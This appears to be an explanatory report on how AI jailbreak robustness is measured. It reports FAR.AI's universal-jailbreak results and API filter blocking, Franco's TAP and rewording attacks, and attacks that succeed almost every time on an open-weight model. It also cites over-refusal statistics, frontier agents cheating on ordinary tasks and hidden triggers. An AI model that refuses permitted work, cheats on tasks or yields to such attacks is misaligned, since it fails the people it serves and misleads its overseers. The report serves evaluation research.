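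*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that FAR.AI ran on commercial systems in June and July 2026. FAR.AI combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks built by an experienced tester. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

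| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |

The ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is more reliable than the dollar figures. One method puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, the lowest of the domains where it broke. A second method, which models an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before confirming them, puts the cost at $206, the highest of those four domains.

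By the rule of three, even if none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, up to 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 requests in a domain also wouldn't count as universal. Timm and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, which they consider more effective against the best-defended models.

They also sent each system the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the API blocked before the model generated anything. The table shows average results across their two sets of requests, which are the same size.

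| Plain requests blocked by the API | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Grok's and Gemini's filters blocked far more requests in biology than in any other domain, and biology was the only domain where the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak against either system. This suggests that the filters accounted for much of the resistance there, although the developers may also have trained the models more thoroughly on biology.

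Timm and colleagues sent Gemini each of the 216 plain requests in the last three domains ten times. The API blocked none of them, and the model gave a harmful answer to only one. Universal jailbreaks still worked in all three domains, so training had suppressed the behaviour there without removing it.

The plain requests don't test Claude Fable 5 itself, because none of them reached the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's API let through 99% of the plain chemical requests, and the model gave no harmful answers to them. No universal jailbreak worked in that domain either. The model's own training may explain these results, but the 99% figure covers only plain requests, and a filter could still have blocked the jailbreaks or the model's answers to them.

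The judge was a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored each answer in three ways. On 600 outputs that FAR.AI staff had labelled, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other outputs. The sample included 200 outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of those were successful jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on the most robust systems is unknown. The leaderboard does not list a funder. According to its *model evaluation* page, FAR.AI also tests models for frontier developers, leads work on evaluations for the EU AI Office and collaborates with the UK AI Security Institute.

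More direct evidence suggests that filters account for much of Fable 5's resistance. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and continued to offer trusted organisations Claude Mythos, which AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes as the version without safeguards. The abilities that the safeguards restrict are therefore still in the model. The US government restricted Fable 5 within days because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic dealt with the problem. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks later, so its result applies to the repaired system.

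*RefusalBench* reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's systems from biological research prompts. In May 2026, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same prompts. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as elsewhere, so if other systems refused 10% of prompts, Anthropic's would refuse about 70%. With so few models, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 78. 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came more from the API than from the models' weights.

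Filters can change which model a test measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5's API refuses flagged requests unless the tester has set Claude Opus 4.8 to answer them instead. On one index of general ability, Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of tasks this way. An attack test with the same setting would partly measure Opus 4.8.

### What unanswered prompts conceal

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. One attack method, TAP, repeatedly rewrote each request based on the model's replies, while another tried a single persuasive rewording. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first appeared in June 2026 with results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

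| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP success, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single rewording, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Single rewording, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under TAP, Fable 5 looks clearly safer than Opus 4.8 only when unanswered attempts are counted. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage came from declining to reply. Under the single rewording, the models differ even among answered attempts, so non-response can't explain that gap.

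An empty reply can come from a filter or from the model, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two. The answered attempts also don't show how Fable 5 would behave without a filter, because a filter probably blocks the most dangerous prompts. The success rates imply that about 48% of TAP attempts on Fable 5 got no answer. Had they all been answered, the success rate could have been anywhere from 5%, if none of those answers were harmful, to about 53%, if all of them were.

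Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful. The judges varied in strictness, with Gemini 3.8 Flash confirming 20% of the answers it reviewed as harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5%. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 was less robust than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model, which may partly explain why attacks on it succeeded more often. No one audited the answers by hand on a large scale. Franco describes the study as independent of all model providers and names no funder.

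FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, whereas Franco confirmed 620 harmful answers from it. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on most requests in a dangerous domain, while Franco counted individual successes across many kinds of harm. Most of those successes came from adaptive attacks. Franco's fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 17 times in 46,956 attempts.

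### Open-weight models without their filters

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without filters, so its resistance has to come from the model itself. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 11 May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. One of them was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, used unchanged.

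While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so these were probably not the empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues described. The published account omits the number of prompts, the judge and the funding. A success rate of 99.6% suggests at least a couple of hundred attempts, and with rates this high, even a fairly poor judge would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion. This is a clear case of suppression, because the model refused every plain request but almost none under attack.

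Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but if a closed system scores higher than an open one, that may be because of its filter. The launch article therefore looks separately at refusals by the API and refusals by the model. A high share of API refusals would mean that the score is mostly evidence about the filter.

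The index combines five tests and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. One test builds on *FORTRESS* (2025), which has 500 expert-written adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart and four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. Another covers common attack techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones. Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a risk taxonomy it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Both companies make AI models, which is a reason to look at how the harms were chosen, though not evidence of bias.

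### When a jailbreak shows only obedience

A successful attack also doesn't prove that a model tends to produce the undesired behaviour. Suppose a prompt tells the chatbot to play a cruel theatre critic, and it insults the nervous speaker 90% of the time. If the same prompt with a kind critic produces praise 90% of the time, the experiment mainly shows that the model follows instructions about tone. A prompt that asks for ordinary feedback and gets an insult 2% of the time is a weaker attack but better evidence that the model tends to insult people.

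A useful control is to replace the harmful part of an instruction with a harmless or opposite one. Testers can also check how much of the output the prompt already contains. A model that repeats an insult from the prompt has shown only that it can copy text, not that it can write a new insult.

A model fails whenever it complies with a dangerous request. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep rewording the request, so the developer mostly needs to know how likely the most effective wording is to elicit that help. Adversarial search measures this fairly directly if the judge checks whether the help is useful.

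The test is less suitable for failures that nobody asks for, such as an agent that deletes files or cheats on a task. These failures arise in ordinary work, so the relevant measure is how often they occur there. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 21 July 2026 that all five frontier models it had evaluated cheated. No one had to jailbreak them, and a low attack success rate on weapons requests would not have predicted the cheating.

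Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, measures the two kinds of failure separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One benchmark measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Another gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. These are Gray Swan's results for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
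|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the two kinds of failure may be related, although three models are too few to tell. The gaps between the models differ greatly in size. Attacks about biological weapons succeeded about twice as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra, but Gemini cheated ten times as often.

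Adversarial search can still help with spontaneous failures if testers restrict it to realistic situations. For example, a search over plausible office tasks could find those where an agent is most likely to cheat. The testers would then need ordinary sampling, or one of the rare-event methods described earlier, to estimate how often such tasks occur and how often the agent fails on them.

### Telling removed, suppressed and filtered behaviour apart

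A developer can distinguish the three cases by repeating tests with the filter off and then changing the model, but no single test is enough. Outside testers need special access to do this.

The table describes each case separately, but a real system may combine a filter with a partly suppressed behaviour. A hidden trigger can make suppressed behaviour look removed in the first three tests, and perhaps in the fourth if the tampering doesn't disturb the trigger. The last test should include a control model that never had the behaviour.

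| Test | Removed | Suppressed | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, filter on | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent or rare | Behaviour absent or rare |
| Plain requests, filter off | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent or rare | Behaviour common |
| Varied and adaptive attacks, filter off | Attacks fail | Some attacks succeed | Behaviour common even without an attack |
| Brief fine-tuning or changes to activations, filter off | Behaviour returns no faster than in the control model | Behaviour returns quickly | Behaviour already present |
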